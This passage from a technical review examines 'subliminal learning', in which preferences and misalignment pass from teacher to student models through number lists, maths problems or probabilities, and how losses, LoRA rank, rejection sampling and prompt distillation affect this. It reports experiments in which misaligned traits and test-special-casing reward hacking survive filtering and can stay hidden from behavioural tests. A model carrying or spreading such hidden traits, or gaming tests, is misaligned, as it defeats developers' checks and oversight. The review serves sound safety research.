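Suppose, for example, that the last hidden layer holds two values, and for some noise image the teacher's values are (3, 1). One extra output adds the two values and another subtracts the second from the first, so the teacher's extra outputs are 4 and 2. A student with the same output layer can match them only if its own hidden values are also (3, 1), whatever weights it uses to compute them. Its digit outputs, which started with the same weights as the teacher's, will then respond to those values as the teacher's would.

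If the student's two extra outputs are swapped, so that the first subtracts and the second adds, the student needs hidden values of (3, −1) to produce 4 and 2. It then matches the teacher's extra outputs exactly, but its hidden values are a distorted version of the teacher's, so its digit outputs are wrong. In a real network, training can also adjust the layer behind the extra outputs, which undoes part of the mismatch. The digit outputs are never trained, so a mismatch there is permanent.

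Brockers and colleagues tested this by adding noise to one output layer at a time. More noise in either layer lowered accuracy. As the explanation predicts, the layer that produces the extra outputs moved partway back towards the teacher's during training, but the digit layer did not.

One experiment keeps the starting weights identical and widens the hidden layers. The teacher still recognises digits, but beyond a certain width the student's accuracy collapses. With very wide layers, the training signal for the student's extra-output layer becomes noisy, and the layer drifts away from the teacher's. Freezing that layer makes accuracy fall much more slowly. A shared initialization is therefore not always sufficient either, because training can destroy the match it provides.

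Brockers and colleagues propose a way to extend this account to language models, which have a single output layer. The tokens in the training data, such as numbers, could serve as the extra outputs, and the tokens that express the trait, such as "owl", could serve as the digit outputs. They cite work by Lee and colleagues, who found that models in one family often place their tokens in similar positions relative to one another. If that is enough for compatibility, a teacher could influence a family of students with different hidden layers. They have not tested this, and they leave open what happens between families with different tokenizers.

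The language-model results only partly support this proposal. It would explain why a preference can pass between Pythia models with separate weights. But it also suggests that transfer should be stronger within a model family than between families, and the rows for separate Pythia runs and for Pythia with OLMo don't show that pattern. Qwen and Llama also have different tokenizers, so transfer from one to the other needs some compatibility beyond a shared vocabulary.

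### The second explanation: a steering vector with different side effects

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues argue that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next). They estimated the vector as the average difference between a model's activations with the instruction and with a neutral one. When they removed the vector's direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote its lists, the lists transferred almost none of the preference. Lists from a model given the vector instead of the instruction did transfer it.

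On this account, some effects of a steering vector, such as more talk of cats, are the same in any model. Others, such as a slightly higher probability for 720 after 384, are accidents of one model's weights. A student that trains on the teacher's lists has to predict more 720s. If it has the same accidental link, shifting its activations along the cat vector is an easy way to do so, and this also makes it talk more about cats. In a model with different weights, the cat vector might make 720 less likely. Training on the lists would then not push that model towards cats, and might push it away.

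To check this, Blank and colleagues extracted vectors for ten traits (four animals and six emotions) from Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They measured each model's loss on a given text without its own vector (*L₀*) and with it added (*L*), and calculated the relative improvement as (*L₀* − *L*)/*L₀*. The vector reliably reduced the loss on text that the same model had written under the trait. OLMo's vectors increased its loss on number lists that Qwen had written. But OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, two models from one family, each predicted the other's text better with their own vectors added, for both number lists and ordinary writing. This gives the account some support and suggests that separate post-training need not remove the effect.

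These tests are encouraging at most, because they compare losses and involve no student trained on another model's lists. Blank and colleagues also set out to explain why transfer between models does not occur, but later work found that it does. Their explanation is consistent with this if the accidental links of two models sometimes overlap. Transfer would then be weak and vary from pair to pair, which is roughly what Tang and colleagues found.

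Another experiment supports the idea that accidental links carry the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes adding random noise to every weight matrix of a model and using the same noisy version as both teacher and student. Transfer became substantially stronger, although the noise should have drowned out the signal if it travelled along meaningful connections, which different models might have in common. The researchers do not claim that this proves accidental links are the only route. Because teacher and student shared the noise, the experiment also did not test transfer between models with different noise.

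Not every trait fits a single steering vector. In letter counting, the student learned more than a fixed shift at one layer. The best vector that Dubiński and colleagues could find raised accuracy to 48.8%, while the best student reached 59.8%. On strings with more than ten occurrences of the letter, which the teacher had not seen in training, accuracy was 0% with the vector and 11.1% for the student.

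Both explanations require the same internal change to make both the teacher's numbers and the trait more likely. A copy of the teacher's base model meets this requirement from the start. If Brockers and colleagues are right, matching output layers could be enough for strong transfer between models with unrelated hidden layers. Blank and colleagues' explanation implies that the hidden layers matter too, because they determine how a shift in activations affects the output. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by giving language models the same output layer but different hidden layers.

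### What it means for a pipeline to be inside the regime

Using different base models for the teacher and student gives a developer good reason to expect less transfer, but it doesn't guarantee that no trait will pass. When the two share a finished checkpoint and the student trains on text sampled from the teacher, transfer of a simple preference is common and often large. When they don't share a checkpoint, transfer is rarer, usually small, and hard to predict for a particular pair. Calling a pipeline "inside the regime" can therefore only mean that its teacher and student are among the pairs where transfer is strong and reliable. Even in those pairs, some traits fail to transfer, as many animal preferences did in Qwen2.5-7B.

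The difference between same-model and cross-model pairs also depends on how the student is trained. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities instead of sampled numbers, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

A weak effect per example can grow with more examples. The preference reached Llama through a million lists, and within one model Feng and colleagues found that more distinct examples strengthen transfer. Developers often train on far larger datasets than the experiments that used 10,000 lists. Whether a small shift would matter depends on the trait. A 3% rate is harmless if the student is naming cats but serious if it is recommending crimes. The cross-model successes through number lists involve simple preferences, so they don't show how readily misalignment would transfer the same way.

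The most important gap for judging real pipelines is between the first row of each family in the table and the rows below it. Pythia students show a median gain of 35 points when they share a finished checkpoint with their teacher, but only 6 when they share just the random initialization. Many commercial pairs fall between these two cases, because the teacher and student share a pretrained ancestor but have since been trained separately.

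## How the loss and the fine-tuning method change transfer

A trait can pass more readily in one teacher-student pair than in another that is equally closely related, depending on the loss and the fine-tuning method the developer chooses. The loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce, determines what the student learns from the teacher. The fine-tuning method determines how freely training can change the student's weights.

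### The three losses as formulas

Let *p*(*a* | *c*) be the probability the student gives to token *a* after the text *c*, and *q*(*a* | *c*) the probability the teacher gives it. A training text has tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, …, and *cᵢ* is the prompt plus every token before *xᵢ*.

In hard-label distillation, the loss is the cross-entropy on the tokens that the teacher sampled:

−Σᵢ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *cᵢ*)

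In logit distillation, the loss is:

Σᵢ Σₐ *q*(*a* | *cᵢ*) log [*q*(*a* | *cᵢ*) / *p*(*a* | *cᵢ*)]

The inner sum runs over every token *a* in the vocabulary. This is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It differs from the earlier logit-distillation formula by a term that doesn't depend on the student, so both train the student identically.

In on-policy distillation, the loss compares the two models' probabilities for the tokens that the student wrote:

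Σᵢ log [*p*(*xᵢ* | *cᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ* | *cᵢ*)]

This is the reverse KL divergence when averaged over everything the student might write. It weights each token by the student's probability, whereas the forward KL weights it by the teacher's.

Suppose the text so far is "At the zoo we saw the", and only three words can follow. A teacher that favors owls gives "lions" 60%, "bears" 30% and "owls" 10%, while the student gives them 70%, 29% and 1%. With natural logarithms, the forward KL is 0.148, and its largest term is the one for "owls", 0.1 × log(0.1/0.01), or 0.230. The reverse KL is 0.075, and its largest term is the one for "lions", which the student overuses. A student that trains on its own sampled words learns about owls mainly when it samples "owls", which happens 1% of the time, but the push to repeat the word is then strong. With the forward KL, "owls" contributes to the training signal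 even if the text never contains the word.

Hard-label and logit distillation would push the student in the same direction on average if the student had unlimited, unfiltered text from the teacher, because the teacher samples each token with probability *q*. Real datasets are finite, so in hard-label distillation the student trains on one draw from the teacher's distribution at each position.

### One misaligned teacher, three losses

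*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compared the three losses using misalignment as the trait. Each teacher was an ordinary instruction-trained model fine-tuned on 4,100 harmful answers of one narrow kind. There were 12 kinds, each combining a subject (medicine, finance or sport) with a format (advice, tutoring, critique or summary). In one example, a user who feels well asks about stopping an antidepressant, and the answer says to simply stop taking the pills.

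The student was a fresh copy of the model the teacher was made from. It trained on 240 everyday prompts from 29 subject areas, with up to five responses to each. For the two losses that use the teacher's text, the researchers had another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, score the teacher's responses, and discarded any that scored poorly for alignment or coherence. They used the same prompts, number of responses and training steps for every loss, and reported the best learning rate for each. The table gives the percentage of answers that were coherent but misaligned, averaged over all 12 kinds of teacher and 12 kinds of test question.

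| Model | Teacher | Hard-label student | Logit student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 36.5 |

On-policy students became about as misaligned as logit students, although they never trained on text that the teacher wrote. To test whether training merely amplified harmful answers that the student already wrote occasionally, Askin and colleagues screened the student's text during training and removed the 15% to 20% of samples that scored poorly. After three epochs, the misalignment rates were within one percentage point of those without the filter.

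The gap between hard-label and logit students may be partly due to the small dataset, which had at most 1,200 responses. Hard-label training had levelled off by its second pass through the data, so more passes would probably not have closed the gap, but more text might have.

### The teacher's probabilities matter more than the text

The everyday prompts include subjects such as health, addiction and personal crises, so they are not clearly unrelated to a teacher's harmful medical advice. An answer can also pass the filter and still lean slightly in a harmful direction. A test with mathematics problems comes closer to hidden trait transmission. After training on up to 7,500 problems from the standard MATH collection, Llama students gave misaligned answers 25.6% of the time with hard labels, 24.5% with on-policy distillation and 31.8% with logit distillation, compared with 6.7% for the original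 model. When the same teachers were used with the everyday prompts, the students' rates were 57.6%, 67.2% and 71.5%, in the same order, with less than a sixth as many training responses.

In logit distillation, the text and the probabilities can come from different sources, so Askin and colleagues could test which of the two carries the trait. When a misaligned teacher supplied probabilities for the MATH dataset's own reference answers, the student's misalignment rate was 21.8%, compared with 28.0% when the teacher had also written the answers. Filtering the reference answers could not have prevented this transfer, because the teacher wrote none of them.

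Another experiment scored one misaligned model's text with a different misaligned model's probabilities. A Qwen3-14B teacher trained on bad medical tutoring produced a rate of 52.8% on its own text and 51.7% on text from a model trained on bad sports summaries. With the roles reversed, the sports teacher produced only 12.8% on the medical model's text. Text from another model family worked nearly as well, with Qwen teachers producing a rate of 62.4% on Qwen text and 58.9% on Llama text.

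In such a pipeline, the shared-initialization condition therefore applies to the model that supplies the probabilities, regardless of which model wrote the text. The experiments don't show how much shared initialization matters for each loss, because every student started from the same model as its teacher.

Askin and colleagues also reversed the process, using the original, aligned model as the teacher for students they had already misaligned. All three losses brought misalignment back to about its original level. Llama's rate fell from 75.3% to 0.4%, and Qwen3-14B's from 70.1% to 0.6%. Logit distillation worked even on 800 of the harmful examples that had misaligned the student, leaving rates of 3.3% and 0.4%.

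The students recovered the aligned teacher's behaviour fully, whereas earlier students had acquired only part of a misaligned teacher's behaviour. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive safety training makes alignment easier to restore than to remove. However, they filtered the misaligned teachers' text but not the aligned teacher's, so the comparison is uneven. Sensible answers to everyday questions also show alignment visibly, so much of the recovery may be ordinary learning rather than hidden transmission.

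### When the trait is visible in the probabilities

The same doubt applies to any experiment that gives the student the teacher's probabilities. A teacher with a preference for bears may assign "bear" a higher probability at many positions, and the student can learn this directly, without hidden transmission.

Tang and colleagues measured how much this contributes in Pythia-160M. Their student models wrote continuations of ordinary text, which were screened for animal words, and learned from only the teacher's *K* most likely tokens at each position. Transfer peaked when *K* was between 5 and 30, and could be stronger than when students learned from all 50,304 tokens. When they set *K* to 10 and removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, transfer between copies of the same model dropped sharply but stayed above that of the controls. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to the larger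 Pythia-410M.

This may explain why students that trained on the teacher's probabilities gained no consistent advantage from a shared base. If those probabilities show the preference directly, any student with a compatible vocabulary can learn it. The part of the preference that passes through unrelated tokens still seems to depend on a close relationship between teacher and student, although the evidence comes from one pair of small models and a few simple preferences.

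Training on the teacher's probabilities also reduces the amount of text a student needs. Tang and colleagues found that reusing a few hundred distinct samples many times gave about 90% of the transfer from 20,000 samples.

### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Most experiments with open-weight models don't update all of the student's weights. They use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. For a frozen matrix *W*₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns, the fine-tuned model uses

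*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *B* is a *d* by *r* matrix, *A* is an *r* by *k* matrix, *r* is the rank, and the constant *α* scales the addition. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16 million numbers, while LoRA of rank 8 trains 64,000.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026) reports that transfer depends on this restriction. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 number lists at many ranks. The cat preference transferred best at rank 8, and the eagle, owl and wolf preferences at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at ranks below and above these, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning.

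If that were the full explanation, the results might apply little to developers who post-train their own models, since they often update every weight. We can't tell from the best-known results whether it is, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the fine-tuning method that produced them.

The inverted U came from the learning rate. The researchers had used one rate for every rank and set *α* equal to *r*, so the factor *α*/*r* was always 1. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains that dividing by *r* makes the best learning rate roughly independent of rank. Without that division, low ranks need higher rates. In a July 2026 post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, Lawrence Feng tuned the rate separately for each rank and discarded students that no longer wrote coherently. The inverted U disappeared, and the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly.

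Whether full fine-tuning transferred the preference depended on the amount of data. With 10,000 lists, no learning rate produced transfer in a fully fine-tuned student. In a fuller study in November, Feng and colleagues found that with 25,800 lists, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat in 3% of answers, compared with 87% for a student trained with rank-1 LoRA. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning transferred the preference strongly too.

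A second dispute concerned the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or a variant of it, which rescales the step for each weight. Blank and colleagues had argued that transfer needs such an optimizer. But Tang and colleagues produced transfer in Pythia-160M with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one learning rate to every weight. They updated all the weights and needed a much higher learning rate than with Adam. Their result also brings the experiments closer to the theorem of Cloud and colleagues, which assumes plain gradient descent. Feng and colleagues found that SGD also produced transfer in Qwen2.5-7B with rank-8 LoRA when they trained on 100,000 distinct lists, but not when they repeated 10,000 lists for the same number of steps.

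*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports similar evidence from Qwen3-VL students trained on 100,000 number lists. The log-probability of the trait answer rose by an average of 3.87 at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256, equivalent to raising the probability about 48-fold and 31-fold. Fully fine-tuned students also showed the cat preference.

Calling the effect a LoRA artifact is therefore too strong, but LoRA makes transfer much easier when data are scarce. Developers may use LoRA, since Thinking Machines found that it performs similarly to full fine-tuning in most post-training scenarios. Developers who update every weight may well have hundreds of thousands of examples, which was enough to transfer a cat preference in these experiments. However, a mixed industrial dataset of that size may not behave like number lists from a single teacher.

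### Why restraining the student strengthens transfer

Feng and colleagues found that low-rank LoRA strengthens hidden trait transmission, even though developers often use regularization to limit side effects. Low-rank LoRA is a form of regularization because it restricts how freely a model can fit its training data.

They added penalties that shrink the LoRA matrices after every update. An L2 penalty multiplies each matrix entry by slightly less than 1, while an L1 penalty moves it towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. With 10,000 number lists, an unpenalised student at rank 256 barely acquired the cat preference. With a well-chosen penalty of either kind, it acquired the preference about as strongly as an unpenalised student at rank 8, or more strongly.

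The pattern also held in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Feng and colleagues selected pairs from existing datasets in which a teacher model with a preference for owls would particularly favour the higher-ranked answer. The setting *β* controls how strongly training keeps the student close to its original behaviour. Raising *β* from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the transfer of the owl preference, and at 0.02 the students barely acquired it. Feng's July post had reported that higher-rank adapters transferred more in preference training. The later study found that low-rank adapters again transferred more than full fine-tuning, but the differences among ranks were small.

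More data had a similar effect, but only if the examples were new. Students at higher ranks that repeated 10,000 lists for 40 epochs still showed less transfer than students that saw 25,800 lists twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can fit its lists either by memorising them or through one simple change, such as a general shift towards cats, that makes them all more likely. Each new list makes memorising harder without making the simple change harder. A penalty or a low rank likewise favours the simple change.

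If this is right, a more complex trait may need a higher rank to transfer at all. Transfer in the digit classifier peaked at ranks between 8 and 64, which offers some support. The traits in the main experiments were simple preferences. Feng and colleagues leave open whether the same relationships hold in on-policy distillation from a model to itself.

### Divergence tokens, reworded prompts and mixed teachers

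Most tokens in a number list carry no information about the teacher's favourite animal. If a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving one would both continue "285, 574, 384" with "720", a student learns nothing about cats from that number. But if the owl-loving teacher would write "719" instead, the number does carry information about the teacher's preference. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, call this a divergence token. They found these tokens by comparing the actual teacher with teachers that had other preferences and were not used in the training.

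Divergence tokens made up about 5% to 18% of positions. The preference still transferred when the researchers computed the loss only on those positions, but there was little or no transfer when they computed it only on the others. This is strong evidence that the divergence tokens carry the signal, and it may also explain why repeating data works less well than adding new data. Any one divergence token may fit several traits, but only the teacher's trait fits all of them, and repeating a list adds no new divergence tokens. Askin and colleagues think mathematics problems may have transferred less misalignment because they produce fewer of these tokens.

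Schrodi and colleagues found that two simple changes to the data mostly suppress the effect: paraphrasing the prompts, which helped even with the biased teacher, and mixing data from Qwen and Gemma teachers that have the same preference. The second result is more surprising because every example still comes from a teacher with the trait. It fits the earlier evidence that links between numbers and animals differ from model to model, since only one teacher's numbers would match the student's own links.

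Industrial datasets often mix many kinds of prompt and several teachers, so they may be less favourable to transfer than a set of number lists from one model. But this variety isn't a reliable safeguard. Askin and colleagues' student models acquired misalignment from prompts on 29 subjects, and neither mixing prompts nor mixing teachers eliminated transfer in every case.

How strongly a student shows a trait also depends on the system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, students trained at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Applying the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt preserved most of the cat and eagle effects. A developer who tests a student under one system prompt could therefore miss a trait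 that appears under another.

### What to check besides lineage

These features help readers judge how closely a pipeline resembles the experiments. The entries on weights and dataset size are based mainly on tests of simple preferences, and no experiment has varied all the features together.

| Feature of the pipeline | Favours transfer | Works against transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | The teacher's token probabilities | Sampled text only |
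| Trainable weights | A low-rank adapter, or a penalty on changes | All weights, with no penalty |
| Distinct examples | Hundreds of thousands | Ten thousand or fewer, even if repeated |
| Teachers | One | Several from different families |
| Prompts | Open-ended ones that leave room for the trait | Narrow ones, such as mathematics problems |
| System prompt in use | The same as in training | Different from the one in training |

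## Models trained on their own filtered outputs

Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by the model itself or a later version of it. Teacher and student then share a base model, and transfer is strongest when they do. But a hidden trait can pass only if the teacher has one that the student lacks, and only some of these pipelines create that difference.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, step by step

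Rejection-sampling fine-tuning needs a set of prompts and a way to check answers, such as reference solutions, tests for code, or a model that scores responses.

1. Sample *k* answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Check every answer.
3. Keep the answers that pass and discard the rest.
4. Fine-tune a model on the kept answers, using the hard-label loss.
5. Return to step 1 with the newly trained model as the sampler.

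If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. With *p* = 20% and *k* = 16, this is 97%, so the method yields training examples even for problems the model usually gets wrong.

Step 4 doesn't specify which weights to fine-tune. Suppose the first round turned a base model *W*₀ into *W*₁, and *W*₁ has written the answers for the second round. The developer can then train on those answers starting from either *W*₁ or *W*₀.

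If the developer continues training from *W*₁, any trait that *W*₁ picked up is already in the student's weights, so it doesn't need to pass through the data. If the developer restarts from *W*₀, the student begins without the trait and can acquire it only from *W*₁'s answers. A developer might restart to get rid of an unwanted trait, but hidden trait transmission could bring it back.

### Why the teacher must differ from the student

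A model that trains on its own unfiltered text has nothing new to learn from it. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to some prompt. Training on sampled answers moves the weights along the average of ∇log *p*(*y*), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. When the model itself supplies the samples, that average is

Σ *p*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*) = Σ ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0

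because the probabilities always add up to 1. A finite sample adds random noise, but no consistent direction.

With a filter, the kept answers follow the distribution *p*(*y*)/*P*, where *P* is the total probability of the answers that pass. The same calculation, summed only over passing answers, gives ∇*P*/*P*, which equals ∇log *P*. The first training step therefore raises the pass rate, much as reinforcement learning would.

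The filter can also strengthen habits that nobody checks. Suppose a model solves half its problems, and uses a table in 30% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Tables appear in 20% of all its answers but in 30% of the correct answers that the filter keeps, so training on those encourages tables. The model learns this habit from visible text, so no hidden signal is required.

Two controls are consistent with the calculation. Students trained on format-filtered numbers from an unprompted GPT-4.1 nano showed no shift comparable to the owl student's. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using an untreated copy of the model as the first teacher. After two generations, the student's activations showed essentially no movement towards an owl preference.

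In a real pipeline, the teacher can differ from the student in several ways. It may have had reinforcement learning that the student hasn't, it may write its answers under a system prompt that the developer later removes, or it may be a later checkpoint than the one the student starts from.

### DeepSeek-R1's training stages

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, documented an unusually clear case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It trained five further models from this base while developing R1.

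| Model | Starting weights | Training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards |
| R1 Dev1 | V3-Base | Fine-tuning on thousands of reworked R1-Zero solutions |
| R1 Dev2 | R1 Dev1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems |
| R1 Dev3 | V3-Base | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, most of them from Dev2 |
| R1 | R1 Dev3 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general prompts |

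R1-Zero learned by trial and error alone. It produced 16 answers to each question, and fixed rules rewarded correct results and the right format. Over 10,400 steps, its score on AIME 2024, a high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

DeepSeek then used R1-Zero as a teacher, sampling several solutions to each of a few thousand prompts and keeping those with a correct answer and a readable format. DeepSeek-V3, the instruction-trained version of V3-Base, refined the reasoning and the summaries. Human annotators also rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more by following their examples, and people checked the results. V3-Base trained on this "cold-start" data and became Dev1. The data came partly from R1-Zero, partly from V3 and partly from people, so this step tests transfer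 less directly than the later one.

DeepSeek trained Dev1 with reinforcement learning to produce Dev2, which became the next teacher. It sampled several answers to each prompt from Dev2 and kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 other examples covering tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. For these, it reused part of DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data and, for some tasks, used V3 to generate reasoning before the answer.

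The detailed count is 804,745 examples: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code, 10,124 in science, 10,395 in logic and 177,812 on general subjects. The first four categories total 626,933, slightly more than the stated 600,000, probably because DeepSeek counts its software-engineering examples under code but describes them as non-reasoning data. Those four categories contain about 94% of the tokens because solutions to reasoning problems are long.

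DeepSeek started both rounds of supervised fine-tuning from V3-Base, according to the paper's training details, even though Dev2 was its best model so far. It therefore used the restarting version of the algorithm. The student was V3-Base, and an RL-trained descendant of V3-Base wrote most of the data.

The restart shows how much a model can pass on through text. Dev3, which was fine-tuned from V3-Base with no reinforcement learning of its own, scored 78.1% on AIME 2024. V3-Base had started from 15.6%, and Dev2, the teacher, scored 74.0%. This transfer is visible because the data consist of worked solutions, but the scores confirm that fine-tuning changed V3-Base substantially and in the teacher's direction.

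DeepSeek also trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, but those students have different bases from their teacher.

### DeepSeek's filter and the one in the mathematics experiment

In Cloud and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a filter checked the teachers' solutions for both correctness and alignment. At least 9,840 solutions per teacher passed the filter, and misalignment still passed to the student.

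DeepSeek filtered its reasoning data for correctness and readability. It checked some answers with rules and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare others with a reference answer. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. None of these checks tests for misalignment. Cloud and colleagues used a stricter filter, which did not stop the hidden traits they studied, so there is no reason to think that DeepSeek's filter would have stopped a similar trait if Dev2 had carried one.

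However, Cloud and colleagues deliberately made their teacher misaligned, whereas nothing indicates that DeepSeek's teacher, Dev2, was misaligned. Dev2's reinforcement learning used rule-based rewards plus a bonus for keeping to one language. DeepSeek observed reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well, but attributes it to a reward model that scored helpfulness. R1's training used rewards of that kind only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, after Dev2 had written its data. This lowers the concern but doesn't remove it, because models can also exploit rule-based rewards, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

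The size of the dataset makes transfer more likely. DeepSeek used over 60 times as many reasoning examples as the mathematics experiment, and its mathematics solutions averaged about 6,100 tokens. DeepSeek presumably updated all the weights, which weakens transfer when data are scarce, but it trained Dev3 on more examples than the 500,000 number lists that were enough for transfer in Feng and colleagues' experiment. This comparison is rough because Dev3's data are far more varied than number lists.

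Dev3 was also an intermediate model. It went through a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and this training might have weakened an inherited trait.

### Llama 3 and repeated restarts

Meta's Llama 3 went through this cycle six times during post-training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In each round, Meta typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers per prompt from a teacher, usually the best chat model of the previous round but sometimes the checkpoint that was strongest in a particular skill. A reward model picked the best answer, and Meta fine-tuned the student on the selected answers and other data, starting from the pretrained weights each time. When the teacher and student were the same size, the teacher had been trained from the student's starting checkpoint, as in DeepSeek-R1.

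Vo and colleagues used number lists to test whether a trait fades or builds up over repeated restarts. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to name the owl, using 90 examples each. Every copy then wrote 30,000 number lists, and a fresh Qwen model trained on those that contained only digits and punctuation. That student wrote the lists for the next fresh model, and the process continued for ten generations.

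The three original teachers mentioned owls in all their answers to questions about choosing an animal. After one generation the rate was 55.6%, and after ten it was 21.1%. The untreated model didn't mention an owl in any of 300 answers. A trait can therefore survive ten generations, even when each starts from a clean model and trains only on numbers. The rate fell most in the first generation, probably in part because only that step changed the training data from text about owls to numbers.

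Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's activations had moved from the base model's in the direction of the teachers' shift. At generation ten, the students retained about 57% of the teachers' shift at the layer the researchers used most. When they removed Qwen's default system prompt, the generation-ten students never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted. Adding a student's shift to the untreated model's activations made that model mention owls in 18.9% of answers, even without the default prompt. A developer who tested such a student only by asking it questions could wrongly conclude that the restart had removed the trait.

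The setting was favourable to transfer because each student trained a small LoRA adapter on data from a single teacher with one strong preference. Vo and colleagues also picked two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in random seed, the share that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, although all eight mentioned owls every time. One teacher wrote mostly words instead of numbers, so the filter left its student too little training data, and the preference died out. A developer who sampled more answers to replace the rejected ones would lose that protection.

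*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated training on text in which the trait was visible. With supervised fine-tuning, traits mostly persisted or weakened, and the rare increases depended on narrow training settings. Continued preference training, however, could strengthen a trait from cycle to cycle while the model still wrote coherently. Restarting from the base model between cycles eliminated that growth.

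The two studies use different kinds of data, so their results are hard to combine, but they suggest that restarting keeps a trait from growing and may not remove it. Nobody has yet repeated the owl chain without restarts. Vo and colleagues propose doing so with continued preference training, to see whether a hidden preference can also grow.

### Prompt distillation

A model often works better with a long, carefully written system prompt, but processing the prompt takes computation every time it is used. In prompt distillation, also called context distillation, a developer trains the model to behave as if the prompt were there. The teacher is the model with the prompt, and the student is the same model without it.

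Let *p*₀ be the original model's probabilities, *s* the system prompt and *c* the rest of the text so far. The teacher's probabilities are *p*₀(*a* | *s*, *c*), and the student's are initially *p*₀(*a* | *c*). These differ only because of the system prompt, since the weights are identical.

The setup in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* shows that the owl experiment has the same structure, but its purpose is different. A developer normally uses prompts related to the behaviour the student should learn, whereas the owl researchers chose an unrelated task. Their result implies that a developer cannot control which parts of a system prompt are distilled simply by choosing the subject of the training data. For example, an instruction about tone or loyalty could reach the student through answers to arithmetic questions.

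The LessWrong post *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* comes closest to testing filtered prompt distillation in a realistic task. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each had one incorrect test. A program could pass all the tests only by special-casing the incorrect one, which the researchers counted as a hack. They used a system prompt to urge the model to pass the tests at any cost, and it hacked 28% of the time.

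The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, kept the ones that weren't hacks, and removed any hacks that remained. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the clean answers without the system prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked more often than the original. When they kept the system prompt during training, the hack rate fell. Both students learned from honest solutions, so the difference came from removing the prompt the teacher had used to write them.

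Much of this effect was visible in the data. The answers included written reasoning, half of which mentioned the tests and 32% of which stated an intention to pass them. The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it in every model, although GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which hacked often before training, still hacked less after it. The researchers conclude that the effect isn't purely hidden transmission, but that some may have occurred in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest. The dataset had only 146 examples, and the researchers didn't train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have helped separate hidden transmission from the influence of the visible reasoning.

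The experiment is still relevant to rejection sampling because it shows that a student can learn the tendency that a check on the final answer was meant to exclude, even when the check is perfect.

### On-policy self-distillation

Several methods from 2026 train the student on the teacher's token probabilities instead of text sampled from the teacher. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) examines a version, introduced by Zhao and colleagues, in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the student's starting weights. The student attempts a problem. The teacher, given the same problem and a reference solution, assigns probabilities to each token of the student's attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the student learns to solve the problem without the reference solution.

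In the earlier formula for on-policy distillation, the teacher's probability *q*(*xᵢ* | *cᵢ*) becomes *p*₀(*xᵢ* | *r*, *cᵢ*), where *r* is the reference solution. As in prompt distillation, the teacher and student initially differ only in their context.

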